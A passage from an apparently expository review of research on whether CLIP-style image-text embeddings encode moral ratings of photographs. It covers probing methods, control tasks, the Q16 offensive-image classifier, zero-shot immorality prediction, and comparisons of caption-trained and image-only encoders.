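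| Trained on tweets without labels | 0.45 | 15 |
| Trained on tweets with labels | 0.71 | 9 |

Training on moral tweets without their labels produced worse clusters than no further training. The off-the-shelf model fitted best with two clusters, which Park and colleagues connect with earlier findings that such models already separate dos from don'ts. After training with labels, the best number was nine, close to the ten categories. A space that separated only good from bad would have stayed at two, and MoralCLIP lacks this kind of evidence that its space makes finer distinctions.

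The average cosines show a similar pattern. On the training tweets, pairs of care tweets averaged 0.81, while care and fairness tweets averaged only 0.25, though both are virtues. Care and harm tweets averaged 0.28, compared with 0.05 for care and cheating, even though half of the triples pushed opposites apart. Both care and harm tweets concern suffering, which seems to have kept them closer together.

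Some of the structure came from the topics of the tweets. Care and purity had a cosine similarity of 0.50 although nothing in the training linked them. Park and colleagues found that the word "god" was common in both, especially in tweets about relief after Hurricane Sandy. Betrayal and subversion had a similarity of 0.51 and shared words such as "Obama" and "protest". A model trained on pictures could likewise learn to associate uniforms with authority or churches with purity.

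*Constructing a Pluralist Moral Sentence Embedding Space using Contrastive Learning* (Park, 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, used a linear classifier on the vectors to predict the labels of tweets. The F1 score, averaged with equal weight for each label, was 36.2 when the embedding space was trained without labels and 56.7 when it was trained with them. A standard BERT language model trained to predict the labels directly reached 62.2, so someone who only needs labels for new tweets would do better with an ordinary classifier. The contrastive space is useful for finding similar tweets, and the same is likely to hold for pictures.

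The tweet labels were no more reliable than the photograph labels, as annotators often disagreed, and most of the topics were American. But other researchers can check the work, since the trained models from *Morality is Non-Binary* have been public since January 2024.

### Work since MoralCLIP

No replication or direct successor of MoralCLIP seems to have appeared by December 2026. Research on morality in image-text models has largely moved to generative models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *MORALISE*, a benchmark for whether such answers agree with human values, criticises earlier work for relying on text or on AI-generated images. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* reports that adding images to moral dilemmas changes the models' decisions and gets around safety training that works on text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do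 VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, argue that a model should be deployed only if its moral judgements both match people's and hold up under pressure. These studies test what a model answers, so they neither confirm nor contradict MoralCLIP's result about which pictures are close together in its embedding space.

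## Reading moral ratings from an unmodified CLIP space

Condez and colleagues concluded that moral understanding does not emerge from ordinary image-text training, but they judged plain CLIP only by the distances between its embeddings. Three other groups kept OpenAI's CLIP encoders unchanged, trained a small model on top, and tried to predict how people judge photographs. The two groups that trained on rated photographs succeeded, while the one that trained on sentences and tested on photographs had much less success.

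### Fitting a probe and checking it

The encoder stays frozen, so the program computes each photograph's embedding once and stores it. The researcher sets some photographs aside, often a fifth of them, and fits the probe to the rest. For ratings on a scale, a common choice is ridge regression. If $x_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$ and $y_i$ its average rating, ridge regression finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

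$$\sum_i\left(y_i-x_i\cdot w-b\right)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. To choose its strength $\alpha$, the researcher splits the training pictures into ten parts, fits the probe on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. The value with the best average result wins. Only then does the researcher run the probe on the pictures set aside and compute the explained variance,

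$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $\bar y$ the average rating of all the test pictures. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that gives every picture the average rating scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Testing on new pictures matters because 512 weights can fit a lot of noise. An ordinary regression without the penalty, fitted to random ratings of four fifths of SMID's 2,941 photographs (about 2,353), would explain about 512/2,352, or 22%, of the variance in those ratings, but none of the variance in random ratings of new pictures.

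The test pictures also have to be more than near-copies of the training pictures. SMID's contributors sometimes submitted the same picture under two web addresses, and Crone and colleagues merged the duplicates they found. But two shots from one photographer's series could still be split between the training and test sets, and a probe could then score well on the test shot because it had fitted the training one. A careful split keeps such pictures in the same set.

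A score means little without something to compare it with. Each of these comparisons guards against a different mistake:

| Comparison | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Give every picture the average rating or the commonest label | A score that looks high only because one label is common |
| Shuffle the ratings among the pictures and repeat the whole procedure | Luck, and errors such as choosing settings on the test pictures |
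| Give each subject (dogs, soldiers) a random score of its own | A probe that has merely memorised one score per subject |
| Use an encoder with random weights | Crediting training with information that any network passes on |
| Use the reliability of the ratings as a ceiling | Expecting the probe to predict noise |

The third comparison adapts an idea from language research in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang call the probe's score on the real task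 minus its score on the control task selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher on the real task but could memorise far more, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It did not reliably help.

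Each photograph occurs only once in SMID, whereas a word occurs many times in a text. If a researcher shuffles the ratings among individual pictures, even a very flexible probe learns nothing that applies to new pictures, so its test score should be about 0. The shuffle therefore catches faults in the procedure but doesn't measure memorisation. Giving each subject a random score, such as 4.1 for all dogs and 1.7 for all soldiers, comes closer to Hewitt and Liang's control. If a probe predicts those scores as well as it predicts moral ratings, it may be predicting the ratings from an average for each subject.

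*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best solution to a word-level one is pure memorisation, which makes it a poor stand-in for a real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran the control on a language model with random weights and found that accuracy fell substantially, so the control score depends on the embeddings as well as on the probe.

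High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes morality, though a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still treats it as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Randomizing the ratings breaks their link with every feature of the images, including blood, uniforms and general pleasantness. A probe that reads only pleasantness would have high selectivity, because pleasantness predicts the real ratings and not the random ones.

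The reliability of the ratings limits how much variance a probe can explain. A single rating of moral valence has a reliability of 0.40 to 0.60, so an average of 35 ratings has a reliability of 0.96 to 0.98. Even a perfect probe would therefore explain only about 96% to 98% of the variance in the averages. For comparison, one person's answers, suitably rescaled, explain roughly 40% to 60% of that variance, so a probe that explains more than 60% predicts the group's averages better than a typical rater does.

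### Separating the worst pictures from the best

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, wanted to find upsetting pictures in large image collections. Question 16 comes from a standard questionnaire for describing datasets and asks whether the data might be offensive, insulting or threatening, or might cause anxiety. To teach CLIP to tell bad pictures from good ones, they used the 962 SMID photographs with a moral valence below 2.5 as bad examples and the 712 above 3.5 as good examples. They left out the 1,267 in between, or 43% of the collection.

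The first test used pairs of written prompts of the form "This image is about something positive." It tried four pairs of labels: "moral" and "immoral", "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy", "good behavior" and "bad behavior", and "positive" and "negative". The last pair worked best, although it is the least specifically moral. Without any labelled photographs, it did about as well as linear probes on encoders trained on ImageNet, which were right about 80% of the time, compared with 57% for calling every picture bad.

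They then used gradient descent to adjust the two sentence vectors until they classified the labelled pictures well, keeping both encoders frozen. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the learned "bad" and "good" vectors after normalisation. The program classifies a picture as bad if $x\cdot z_1>x\cdot z_2$, which is the same as $x\cdot(z_1-z_2)>0$. The learned prompts are therefore a linear probe initialised from text. Because they no longer correspond to any sentence, their accuracy is evidence that moral valence can be read from the embeddings, but only the written prompts test whether it can be read using text.

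Schramowski and colleagues tested on pictures left out of training, in ten rounds:

| Encoder | Its training data | What they trained on SMID | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Linear probe | 78.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Whole network | 80.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | Linear probe | 82.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | Whole network | 85.0% |
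| ResNet-50 | CLIP's image-text pairs | Two prompt vectors | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP's image-text pairs | Two prompt vectors | 94.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP's image-text pairs | Two prompt vectors | 96.3% |

About 60 labelled photographs, 4% of the training set, were enough to take the ViT-B encoders above 90%. The search started from the written prompts, which already pointed in roughly the right direction. Without that start, so few examples could hardly have located a direction in 512 dimensions.

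Schramowski and colleagues credit the language in CLIP's training for its better results. Their comparison of three ResNet-50 encoders makes that plausible, because CLIP's encoder beat the other two even when they retrained those completely. But CLIP had learned from 400 million pictures, over 300 times as many as the smaller ImageNet contains. Its pictures were also more varied, since ImageNet's classes are objects and animals, while pictures from the web also show riots, funerals and hospital wards. The captions, the number of pictures or their variety could each explain the gap, and only a comparison of encoders trained on the same pictures with and without captions can isolate the effect of the captions.

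Schramowski and colleagues' scan of ImageNet made it clearer what the learned direction responds to. For this scan, they counted only pictures rated below 1.5 as bad examples, to make the classifier more cautious. It flagged 40,501 of 1.33 million pictures. The most common classes among them were gas masks (797 pictures), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725), but it also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. In a second collection, OpenImages, it found photographs of the torture of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which human annotators had labelled "person" and "clothing". The classifier has learned something broader than wrongdoing, since spiders frighten people without doing anything immoral. That suits a search for upsetting content, but it means that the 96.3% figure does not measure how well CLIP's embeddings represent right and wrong.

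### Predicting the whole scale

Zhu and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the average ratings of all SMID photographs, including those with middling ratings. They trained on four fifths of the photographs, tested on the rest, and chose the penalty by three rounds of tenfold cross-validation. Their encoder was CLIP's ViT-B/32. They also made a greyscale copy of every picture and captioned the pictures with a Microsoft service, because Google's rejected some of the sensitive ones. The "joint" input is the sum of the image vector and CLIP's vector for the caption.

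| Input | Moral valence | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, word counts | 0.375 | 0.387 | 0.305 | 0.415 | 0.444 | 0.337 |
| Caption, best general sentence encoder | 0.452 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.458 | 0.501 | 0.363 |
| Caption, CLIP | 0.431 | 0.468 | 0.352 | 0.470 | 0.517 | 0.363 |
| Greyscale image, CLIP | 0.625 | 0.588 | 0.542 | 0.610 | 0.621 | 0.534 |
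| Colour image, CLIP | 0.674 | 0.636 | 0.580 | 0.641 | 0.656 | 0.576 |
| Joint, CLIP | 0.676 | 0.651 | 0.570 | 0.643 | 0.670 | 0.582 |

A linear probe on the embeddings of the colour images explains 67.4% of the variance in moral valence. This is more than a typical single rater explains (40% to 60%) but well below the ceiling of 96%. About three tenths of the variance is therefore common to people's ratings but not found by the probe. The foundation columns measure only how relevant each foundation is, so a high score there doesn't show that the probe can tell loyalty from betrayal.

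An $R^2$ of 0.674 is roughly consistent with the 94.5% accuracy in the Q16 result for the same encoder, once we account for the pictures with middling ratings that the Q16 test leaves out. If the ratings and the predictions both followed bell curves with this $R^2$, a correlation of 0.82, a classifier based on the predictions would separate the bad third of SMID from the good quarter about 93% of the time. If it had to place every picture above or below the median, it would be right only about 81% of the time. SMID's ratings do not follow a bell curve exactly, but the comparison shows how much dropping the pictures that are hard to judge raises the accuracy.

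Zhu and colleagues conclude that captions alone cannot capture people's moral responses to pictures. The evidence is strong for the captions they used, since every image-based score is well above every caption-based one. But those captions came from a service that writes one short sentence per picture, which leaves out most of the scene. A longer description that included details such as a man's raised fist and a child's expression might do much better, so the result doesn't show how much language in general could convey.

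Even the word counts score 0.375, more than half the score for colour images. Words such as "soldier", "police" and "saluting" predicted relevance to authority, and "crashed", "destroyed" and "explosion" predicted relevance to care. Much of the moral rating can thus be predicted from what is in the picture.

Adding the caption to the image raises the $R^2$ for moral valence by 0.001 and lowers it for fairness by 0.009. Zhu and colleagues take the small average gain as evidence that text improves the prediction, but with about 590 test pictures, a single $R^2$ of this size has a standard error of about 0.02. The captions also came from the same pictures, so they could at most make information already in the pictures easier to read.

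The greyscale result is more informative. The probe keeps 93% of its explained variance without colour, so it cannot depend mainly on red blood or blue skies. Zhu and colleagues interpret the 7% loss as a sign that colour carries moral meaning for CLIP, as it does for people. The loss could also arise because CLIP processes greyscale photographs less well, or because it groups them with old photographs, as it did when Condez and colleagues searched with the handshake.

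The experiment has no control with shuffled ratings, but this matters little, because a penalized linear probe tested on separate pictures would almost certainly score near 0 on them. It matters more that the experiment doesn't include an image encoder trained without text. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the table whether CLIP's captions contributed to the result.

### Training on sentences, testing on photographs

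Jeong, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-shot Visual Commonsense Immorality Prediction*, tried to identify immoral pictures without using rated photographs. If CLIP puts a picture and its description in the same place, a classifier that recognises immoral sentences should also recognise immoral pictures. They trained a small neural network on CLIP's embeddings of 13,910 texts from the ETHICS dataset, which labels everyday actions as clearly wrong or not. About half are short statements such as "I punched my friend", and the rest are long Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. They then gave the network CLIP's embeddings of pictures.

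The classifier's accuracy on new sentences was 74.4% with ViT-B/32, 75.0% with ViT-B/16 and 79.2% with the larger ViT-L/14. On the SMID photographs the order reversed, with F-measures of 0.591 for ViT-B/32, 0.552 for ViT-B/16 and 0.511 for ViT-L/14.

Those F-measures need a baseline. With precision $P$ and recall $R$, Jeong and colleagues used

$$F=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

which rewards finding the immoral pictures more than it punishes false alarms. They counted 962 of SMID's photographs as immoral and kept the neutral ones among the rest. A program that calls every picture immoral has a recall of 1 and a precision of 962/2,941, or 0.33, which gives an F-measure of 0.71. That is higher than any of the three scores. Even if only a quarter of the pictures were immoral, this program would score 0.63.

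The same problem affects their other tests. On a set with equal numbers of violent and non-violent scenes, the best score was 0.807, while labeling every scene immoral would score 0.83. Their own benchmark of 2,172 pictures, from web searches for things like burglary and exam cheating, contains only immoral pictures. The score of 0.962 there shows that the classifier often labels pictures immoral, but labeling every picture immoral would give a perfect score.

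Some of the classifier's ability does transfer, however. When Jeong and colleagues averaged its output over the frames of short videos, it separated violent from non-violent clips with 72.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They also had 172 people rate how immoral 100 pictures were on a five-point scale. The median rating was 3.14 for ImageNet pictures that the classifier had scored above 0.9, and 1.91 for ordinary photographs from another collection.

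In a follow-up study, *Localization and Manipulation of Immoral Visual Cues for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, some of the same researchers (Park, Moon and colleagues) tuned the settings and normalised the embeddings. The SMID score rose to 0.621 with ViT-B/32. It was 0.620 with ALIGN, a different image-text model, and only 0.446 with ViT-L/14. All three scores are still below 0.71.

One likely reason for the failure is the gap between text and image vectors. In a simplified example, a linear classifier gives immoral sentences a score of about +1 and moral ones about −1, with the boundary at 0. Moving from sentences to pictures shifts every vector, and therefore every score, by roughly the same amount. If the scores shift by −1.5, immoral pictures score −0.5 and moral pictures −2.5, so the classifier labels them all moral even though it ranks them correctly. If the scores shift by +1.5,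 it labels them all immoral.

A low F-measure could result from this misplaced boundary or from a wrong direction. The study with human raters gives some evidence that the ranking was at least partly right. A researcher could check by reporting a score that depends only on the ranking, or by using a few dozen rated photographs to adjust only the boundary. Jeong and colleagues' network has a hidden layer, so the shift could also have put some images in the wrong order.

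Written prompts largely avoid this problem because both are text, and any offset their vectors share cancels in $z_1-z_2$. This may be why a pair of plain sentences separated SMID's extremes about as well as an ImageNet probe did, while a classifier trained on thousands of moral judgements did poorly. However, the two tests also differ in whether they include the neutral pictures.

The training texts are a second likely reason. In one Reddit post, a student lies to a teacher to get away from a classmate on a school trip, which a photograph of a bus would not show. CLIP's text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the long posts average 417 words, so it processes only their beginning. On a harder set of test sentences, all three versions of the classifier were right between 47% and 50% of the time, which suggests that they had learned more about surface features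 of the texts than about the actions. RoBERTa, a language model trained only on text, reached 63.4% on the hard set and 90.4% on the ordinary one. The larger CLIP model's advantage on text may have come from such surface features, which would explain why it did not carry over to pictures.

### Readable without organising

Plain CLIP thus predicts moral ratings well, yet a picture's nearest neighbours share its moral labels only slightly more often than chance. A small example shows how both can be true.

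Suppose one coordinate of each 512-dimensional embedding is +0.1 for morally good pictures and −0.1 for bad ones, and the other 511 are unrelated to morality. The cosine of two normalised vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates, so the moral coordinate adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the cosine of two good pictures and subtracts 0.01 from the cosine of a good and a bad one. Moral class therefore changes a cosine by only 0.02, while a change of subject can easily change it by 0.3.

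Take the photograph of the nurse bandaging a child's knee as the query:

| Other picture | Contribution of the other 511 coordinates | Contribution of the moral coordinate | Cosine | Cosine after stretching the moral coordinate fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse slaps a child in the same clinic | 0.80 | −0.01 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| A footballer carries an injured teammate | 0.50 | +0.01 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
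| A man kicks a dog | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

The nearest neighbour is the picture of the slap, because it shares the clinic, the uniform and the child. The moral attribute therefore does not determine which pictures are close together. A probe that uses only the moral coordinate still sorts every picture correctly, and it is right about 98% of the time if other influences add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the coordinate.

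A pair of prompts can also detect it. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, a difference of 0.02 between an image's cosine similarities to the "good" and "bad" prompts gives the closer prompt a probability of 0.88. The subject of the picture has little effect because it raises or lowers both similarities together.

The last column of the table shows the results after multiplying the moral coordinate by five and normalising the vectors again. The footballer now comes first. This adds no information to the space, and a probe would do exactly as well as before, but the attribute now organises the space. MoralCLIP's training may have done something similar, in addition to whatever the model newly learned. To find out how much, a researcher could stretch plain CLIP's frozen embeddings along the directions that a probe finds and compare the retrieval score with MoralCLIP's 71.68.

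Real embeddings are less tidy than the example. Schramowski and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings of the SMID pictures along their first two principal components, the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The second component roughly separated good pictures from bad ones. The encoder trained on ImageNet showed no clear pattern of this kind. This suggests that moral valence, or something closely tied to it, is one of the larger differences between pictures in SMID, and CLIP's distances must reflect it to some extent. The component would probably rank lower in a collection of ordinary web photographs, because SMID's contributors searched for cruelty and compassion. Condez and colleagues also noticed some grouping in unmodified CLIP, with weapons in one place and animals in another, and attributed it to what the pictures show.

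The paper's own labelling classifier succeeded with all but the last layer of CLIP's image encoder unchanged, which is further evidence that CLIP's features predict moral labels. The paper's conclusion therefore holds for distances in the space, but not for whether moral ratings can be read from it. The written prompts are at least some evidence against the conclusion for whether text can pick out those ratings. None of the three kinds of test can establish "moral understanding", because a probe that recognises hospitals, weapons and smiling faces would also predict the ratings fairly well.

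### The same tests on newer encoders

All three studies used encoders that are now several generations old. *DINOv3* (2025) names SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder as the strongest public encoders trained with text in 2025, though DINOv3 itself learns from images alone. Versions of SigLIP 2 take all the top places in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (October 2026). SMID scores for these encoders are hard to find, though they would be easy to produce, since ridge regression on 2,941 stored vectors takes seconds and Zhu and colleagues published their code. Until someone reports such scores, 0.674 is best read as the result for a small encoder from 2021.

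A probe on the final embedding alone could miss information about moral ratings in an encoder's earlier layers. *Sophon* (2026) tested whether linear probes could read spatial direction, such as left or right, from each layer of frozen encoders. Probes on CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 (the predecessor of DINOv3) all reached about 85%, even though DINOv2 was trained without captions. In SigLIP and DINOv2, the information was concentrated in the middle layers, between the 11th and the 20th. Moral ratings may not follow the same pattern.

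Comparing layers by accuracy alone can mislead, as Hewitt and Liang found with ELMo. Its first layer was slightly more accurate than its second on parts of speech (97.2% against 96.6%) but had lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher on accuracy only because it made individual words easier to recognise. An image layer that identifies subjects very precisely could similarly score well on moral ratings for that reason alone.

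*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and Jin, 2026), which tests models that answer in words, avoids this difficulty by keeping the picture fixed. It pairs each of 8,444 images with several possible actions and collects human ratings of how acceptable each action is. The models' overall ranking scores were high. But when they had to order two actions for the same image, they agreed with people only 53% to 62% of the time, even when the average human ratings differed by at least one point on a five-point scale. Guessing would give 50%. One could run the same test on an embedding model that accepts a picture and a sentence together, by training a probe on its joint vectors.

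## Separating moral content from visual content

A linear probe on CLIP's image vectors explains about two thirds of the variance in moral ratings, but we can't tell from that score what the probe responds to. It could be smoke and mud, guns and hospital beds, how unpleasant the scene is, or someone doing wrong. Testing whether a space carries morality "beyond visual content" can rule out some of these explanations, but the phrase can mean three things.

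Moral content "beyond visual content" can mean information beyond colour and texture, so that a probe does better than one that uses only those features. It can mean information beyond which objects are present, so that a nurse bandaging a child and a nurse slapping a child in the same clinic get different scores. Or it can mean information that isn't visible at all, such as whether the man wheeling a bicycle away owns it. Experiments can test for the first two, but no image vector can contain the third, however its encoder was trained.

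### What captions can add to an image vector

An image encoder computes its vector from the pixels alone. Write $x$ for a picture, $f(x)$ for its vector and $m$ for its moral rating. Then

$$\min_g\,\mathbb{E}\left[(m-g(f(x)))^2\right]\;\ge\;\min_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[(m-h(x))^2\right]$$

The left side is the smallest average squared error that any rule $g$ can reach from the vectors, and the right side is the smallest that any rule $h$ can reach from the pixels. Every rule for vectors gives a rule for pixels, because a program can compute $f(x)$ and then apply $g$. The right side is therefore a minimum over at least as many rules, and it doesn't depend on the encoder. Training with captions changes $f$, so it can bring the left side closer to the right side but never below it.

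SMID's ratings do not require any information about a photograph beyond the image itself, since the raters also judged the photographs by looking at them. But the raters knew what the visible things meant, and the pixels do not contain that knowledge.

Captions can supply some of that knowledge. Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Inferring Offensiveness In Images From Natural Language Supervision*, an earlier version of the Q16 work, searched ImageNet with a classifier built on CLIP and SMID. The classifier picked out swastikas on mailbags and people in Ku Klux Klan robes, which look different but are connected by history. An encoder trained on captions about both may place them close together, and a probe trained on pictures of one could then recognise the other. An image-only encoder may preserve both shapes just as well, but the probe would need labelled examples of each. Schramowski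 and Kersting did not test this explanation.

Language training can therefore change which visible differences an encoder keeps and how easily a probe can use them. Image-only training also affects what an encoder keeps. SimCLR, a common method, makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the encoder to match them. The encoder learns to ignore tint and framing, while CLIP learns to ignore details that don't help match an image to its caption. Either could lose a small detail that changes how people judge a scene, such as a syringe on a table.

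### Colour, texture and objects

Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025), in *MoralNet*, compared moral predictions with predictions from simpler properties of the same pictures. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an object-recognition network from 2012, to sort SMID's photographs into ten categories, the virtue and the vice of each moral foundation. They trained it on 2,352 photographs and tested it on the other 589. The baselines were classifiers that received only one kind of information:

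- the picture's colours
- its power spectrum, which measures how much of the contrast is in coarse patterns and how much in fine ones
- the number of people in it
- the probabilities that the original AlexNet assigns to its 1,000 object classes

MoralNet classified 27.4% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 23.6% for the object baseline. Colour and texture helped very little. Zhu and colleagues also found only a small loss when they removed colour from SMID, so the moral categories depend on more than colour and texture.

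The evidence that MoralNet detects anything beyond objects is weak. Its lead of 3.8 percentage points is about 22 of the 589 pictures, which is only 1.5 standard errors if the two models' mistakes are unrelated. The object baseline was also poor, because about 120 of AlexNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of people. A baseline built on these classes carries little information about soldiers, patients or crying children. MoralNet's lead could come from recognising things that those classes leave out.

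Both accuracies are low, partly because every photograph in SMID seems to have received one of the ten moral categories, including the many that raters found neutral. The numbers of training and test pictures add up to the full dataset. A classifier has no good way to tell whether a neutral picture, such as a bicycle leaning against a wall, belongs under loyalty or purity.

Lauer and colleagues also scanned the brains of 30 people while they judged 120 of the photographs. A linear classifier using activity in the occipital lobe, which processes vision, could tell any two of the ten categories apart more often than chance. The activity also predicted the values in MoralNet's last layer, with an average correlation of 0.19, or about 80% of the maximum possible given the noise in the scans. The correlation was weakest for authority, at 0.08.

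These tests held out one person at a time, but that person had seen the same 120 pictures as everyone else. With about 12 pictures per category, a classifier can succeed by learning what those particular pictures look like. If several of the degradation pictures showed rubbish and several of the loyalty pictures showed crowds, activity in the visual cortex would differ between the two categories without any moral perception. Holding out pictures as well as people would test this.

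Research on feelings gives much firmer evidence about texture. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, fitted linear probes to every layer of 180 vision networks to predict how exciting, pleasant and beautiful people found photographs. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, and later ones to objects and scenes. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings rose by 0.42 on average from the first layer to the last. They also tested 72 of the networks with random weights, and none did better than its trained counterpart on any of the ratings. Among 24 other networks with the same architecture and training pictures, those trained to recognise objects or scenes predicted feelings better than those trained on tasks such as finding edges or estimating depth.

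### Encoders trained with and without captions

To find out what captions contribute, a researcher has to compare encoders that differ in nothing else. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, did this for beauty. They used OASIS, a collection of 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, for which between 100 and 110 people had rated the beauty of each picture. They divided the explained variance by the amount that the reliability of the ratings allows:

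$$\text{share of explainable variance}=\frac{r^2}{r_{\text{split}}^2}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and $r_{\text{split}}$ is the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the raters, corrected for the smaller size of the halves. For beauty, $r_{\text{split}}$ was 0.988, so dividing by its square changes the result very little. A correlation of 0.90 gives 0.81/0.976, or 83%.

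Eighteen image-only encoders explained 60.7% on average, and the best explained 74.6%. OpenAI's CLIP models explained between 80.5% and 87%. The number of training pictures can't account for the gap on its own, because the best image-only encoder learned from about a billion pictures and CLIP from 400 million. But the encoders also learned from different pictures and had different architectures.

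The controlled comparison uses the SLIP models, nine encoders from Facebook that were all trained on the same 15 million captioned pictures. They come in three sizes. Each size has one model trained only on the pictures (with SimCLR), one trained only to match pictures with captions (as in CLIP), and one trained on both tasks at once. Conwell and colleagues used the same models in the 2025 paper, where they averaged over four sets of ratings: the excitement, pleasantness and beauty of the OASIS photographs, and the beauty of a second collection of artworks, faces, buildings and landscapes.

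| Comparison | Ratings | Model size | Gain in share of explainable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions instead of image-only | Beauty (2024) | Average of three | 0.010, not significant |
| Both tasks instead of image-only | Beauty (2024) | Average of three | 0.067 |
| Captions instead of image-only | Four sets (2025) | Small | 0.041 |
| Captions instead of image-only | Four sets (2025) | Base | −0.009, not significant |
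| Captions instead of image-only | Four sets (2025) | Large | 0.046 |
| Both tasks instead of captions | Four sets (2025) | Large | 0.121 |

Captions on their own therefore gave small gains or none, and their effect did not follow a consistent pattern across model sizes. In the 2024 study, captions helped slightly in the small and base models and hurt slightly in the large one, while in the 2025 paper the base model was the exception. Both papers calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the raters, so the intervals do not account for the choice of photographs or random variation in training. There is only one model of each kind and size, and a second training run could easily change a difference of 0.04.

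Combining the two tasks helped at every size in both papers. This is the best evidence that captions contribute something, but the combined models also had an extra task to learn from. Training a model on two image-only tasks would show how much of the gain comes from the captions and how much from the extra task.

Conwell and colleagues found that OpenAI's large CLIP scored another 0.121 above even the best SLIP model, the large one trained on both tasks, and they take this as a strong sign that the training images matter. (They print the same figure and interval for this gap as for the last row of the table, so one of them may be a copying error.) In the 2025 results, OpenAI's best model reached 87.0%, the best network trained on class names 72.9%, and the best image-only encoder 68.8%. Comparing only these three would suggest that language adds 14 to 18 points, several times the gain from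 captions alone in the controlled comparison.

Training with class names made no measurable difference either. Among encoders trained on ImageNet images, 22 trained without the names had an average correlation of 0.688 with people's feelings, and those trained with them averaged 0.685.

Captions might also help simply because some already contain the judgement. Conwell and colleagues give the example of "a picture of a beautiful sunset". Training an encoder on that caption is, in effect, training it on a rating. The same would be true for morality with captions such as "heroic rescue" or "brutal attack". Conwell and colleagues suggest controlling for emotional words in the captions.

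Conwell and colleagues also tested how well a description alone predicts a photograph's beauty rating. They had a program turn CLIP's vector for each photograph into a caption, then predicted the rating from the caption. Word counts explained 19% of the explainable variance, and the language model GPT-2's representation of the same captions explained 39%. A better captioning program and a better text encoder raised the figure to 60%, compared with 83% for the image vector. Better captions might likewise narrow the gap that Zhu and colleagues found between text and images on moral ratings.

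In another test, they passed CLIP's image vector through GPT-2 without first turning it into words. None of GPT-2's layers explained more than 85.3%, compared with 84.8% for CLIP's image encoder alone. This result is expected from the inequality above, because a language model that receives only the vector has no further information about the photograph.

### The missing comparison for moral ratings

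Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for moral ratings. The closest is the Q16 comparison of three ResNet-50 encoders, but these differed in both training images and prediction method.

The experiment would take little compute, because the nine SLIP models are public. A researcher could compute each model's vectors for SMID's 2,941 photographs and fit the same ridge regression with the same training and test split. Resampling the photographs as well as the raters would give more realistic confidence intervals. If the image-only models explained about as much of the variation in moral ratings as the caption-trained ones, captions would not be needed to make moral valence readable from the vectors. If they explained much less, the next step would be to train a model on captions without words such as "cruel" and "hero", to find out whether the caption-trained models had learned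 from the judgements in the text or from the descriptions.

The comparison should also vary the number of labelled photographs. With 2,000 examples, a probe can learn from the labels that guillotines and gas masks count as bad, but with 60 it has to rely on what the encoder already groups together, so training the encoder on captions may make more difference. Testing whether a written prompt finds the attribute is possible only for models with a text encoder.

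Results for beauty may not hold for morality. Much of a landscape's beauty is visible in its light and layout, while moral judgement depends more on what people are doing and what their uniforms and gestures mean. Captions often mention actions and roles, so they could contribute more to moral ratings than to beauty ratings.

### War photographs in the *New York Times*

Zhu and colleagues applied their moral probe to unrated photographs from GoodNews, a collection of more than 466,000 *New York Times* pictures published between 2010 and 2018. They averaged the predicted moral valence by region and by newspaper section. Pictures from New York and the rest of the United States scored as more moral than pictures from Europe, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Pictures from Africa and the Middle East scored as more relevant to care and purity than those from other regions.

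Zhu and colleagues describe these differences as implicit biases, and their journal version, published in April 2026, keeps that conclusion. They explain the differences by saying that the pictures from Africa and the Middle East typically show war and its aftermath. As evidence, they give two sample captions, one about children in treatment after a gas attack and one about rebels with a dead commander. They do not count the war pictures or run a comparison without them.

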